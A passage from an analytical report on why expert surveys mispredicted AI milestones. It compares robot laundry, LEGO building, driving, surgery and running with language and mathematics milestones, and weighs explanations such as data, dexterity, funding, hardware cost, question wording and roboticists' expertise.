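This explanation fits trucks and surgery best. It fits laundry poorly, because a robot can shake out a badly folded shirt and start again. Memo does this, and the retries count towards its time, so mistakes in folding laundry show up partly as slower times. LEGO bricks can also be taken apart without damage, but robots rarely manage to notice and repair their mistakes when building with them.

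A robot can succeed many times in a row and still be too unreliable for a job. GEN-1 folded T-shirts 86 times in a row without intervention, but a robot that failed 3.4% of the time would have a 5% chance of doing the same. GEN-1's 1,800 consecutive successes at packing blocks are much stronger evidence of reliability.

Robots from Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, sorted over 100 million packages in four years and gathered 22 years' worth of data, or about seven seconds per package. Even with this much experience at one job, they still drop a package a few times an hour. At three drops an hour, their success rate would be about 99.4%, which is good enough for a warehouse with a person nearby but far too low for connecting wires in a wall.

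Physical tasks get harder when a robot moves faster, because objects slide and swing, camera images blur, and the robot has less time to react. Writing text faster doesn't cause these problems. Robots trained by teleoperation also learn from slow examples, because people work slowly when they control a robot through a delay and can't feel the object.

Generalist AI partly credits its use of wearable devices for GEN-1's ability to assemble a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models. The same 2.8-fold speedup would cut Memo's typical time for a T-shirt from 2 minutes 15 seconds to 48 seconds, within the generous one-minute limit for a shop employee. But nobody has shown such a speedup on cloth from an untidy heap. Memo was also slow despite having learned from people wearing gloves, so slow demonstrations can't be the whole explanation.

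### Money and hardware

Investors spent little on robotics when the first survey went out. Start-ups in all branches of robotics raised roughly $2 billion in 2016, according to the trade press at the time. Makers of humanoid robots alone raised nearly $12 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, according to figures from the data company Dealroom that Lichtenberg cites, more than double the record set in 2025. Total robotics funding grew more than sixfold, since the 2026 figure excludes every other kind of robot.

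Most of this money is recent, so it has had little time to produce results. It came late partly because of the data shortage. When OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021, its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that the company made faster progress in fields where data was available. Money and talent went to language models first because those were already improving.

More money earlier would probably have helped with laundry, but the pace of progress doesn't depend on funding alone. Companies spent heavily on self-driving vehicles throughout the decade and still haven't automated truck driving. In contrast, Honor said it had been making humanoid robots for only a year when one of them beat the human running record.

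Robot hardware will also stay expensive for longer than computing did. Brooks, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), argues that engineers could keep shrinking the parts of a chip, while a robot has to stay big and strong enough to lift real objects. Brooks thinks smaller machines might eventually cut the price by a factor of four.

Price is a direct factor only in the occupation milestones, such as truck driver and surgeon. It also matters indirectly, because a lab that can afford only ten robots instead of a thousand collects less data.

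The next table compares the explanations across the milestones.

| Milestone | Useful practice in simulation | Needs fine contact | Mistakes easy to undo | Large commercial effort | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km race | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | Met |
| Laundry | Limited | Little | Yes | Yes | Not met, mainly on speed |
| LEGO | Limited | Yes | Yes, if noticed | No | Not met |
| Truck driver | Partly | Only outside the cab | No | Yes | Not met |
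| Surgeon | Limited | Yes | No | Yes | Not met, not yet due |
| House wiring | Limited | Yes | Partly | No | Not met, not yet due |

Six cases are too few to separate four explanations that overlap this much. The race is the only case in which practice in simulation was useful and fine contact was unnecessary. These two advantages are closely linked because contact makes simulation so unreliable for handling objects. The table therefore can't show whether data or touch matters more. The race was also the only milestone that required a single, continuous skill, and the table would look the same if that explained the difference.

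### Whether the wording was harder

Some of the physical tasks have stricter requirements than the language tasks. The laundry robot has to match someone who folds clothes for a living, and the LEGO robot has to build any set. The translation system only had to match an amateur translator, and the essay only had to earn a good mark at school.

Some of the physical tasks would count as met if their wording had been less demanding. Memo would have met the laundry task by July 2026 if the task had required only folding most clothes from a heap, at any speed. A robot would have met the LEGO task in 2025 if the task had required only a model of a few dozen ordinary bricks and had allowed special tools and human repairs. With these changes, three of the four physical tasks would count as met, about the same share as for the language, programming and mathematics tasks if most of the disputed cases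 were counted as met.

The dates would still differ. AI met the Python milestone in 2021 and the essay milestone in 2023, years before a robot could fold unfamiliar clothes in unfamiliar homes. Some of the hardest milestones in the surveys, such as the Putnam competition and the unsolved problems, were also among those that AI met earliest relative to the forecast.

The wording of the questions is an even weaker explanation for the forecasting errors, because respondents could read that the laundry robot had to be as fast as a shop employee and still gave a date of 2022. They may have read quickly and pictured an easier task, as people often do with long questionnaires, but the surveys provide no way to test this.

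### Whether roboticists would have done better

Probably few of the respondents had spent years seeing robots fail at handling objects. People with that experience might well have given later dates for folding laundry and assembling LEGO.

There is little direct evidence for this, because no one seems to have surveyed a large group of roboticists about the laundry or LEGO tasks. The closest comparison is Walsh's 2017 survey, in which roboticists' and other AI experts' predictions about AI in general differed by only four years.

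Individual roboticists have been more cautious. In January 2018, when the survey's laundry date was still four years away, Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030. In 2025 Brooks wrote that profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years off. Scientific American contrasts this with a remark six months earlier by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the problem was only a few years from being solved. The Robot Report describes a similar split between Huang and Elon Musk on one side and roboticists such as Goldberg on the other.

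These are a few well-known people whom journalists quote because they disagree, so their views can't be taken as those of the whole profession. Many of the optimists founding robot companies are roboticists too. Brooks and Goldberg have also founded companies that compete with humanoid makers for customers and investors.

A lack of robotics expertise also does not explain the largest errors. The respondents' dates for the Putnam competition and the unsolved problems were about 24 years too late, even though AI reached both milestones with the methods that machine learning researchers study. Their date for laundry is off by about five years so far. Their date for running was roughly right or somewhat too late, although they had no more expertise in running than in folding. Roboticists might have given better dates for laundry and LEGO, but to get the order of the milestones right, they would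 have had to foresee the rapid progress in language and mathematics.
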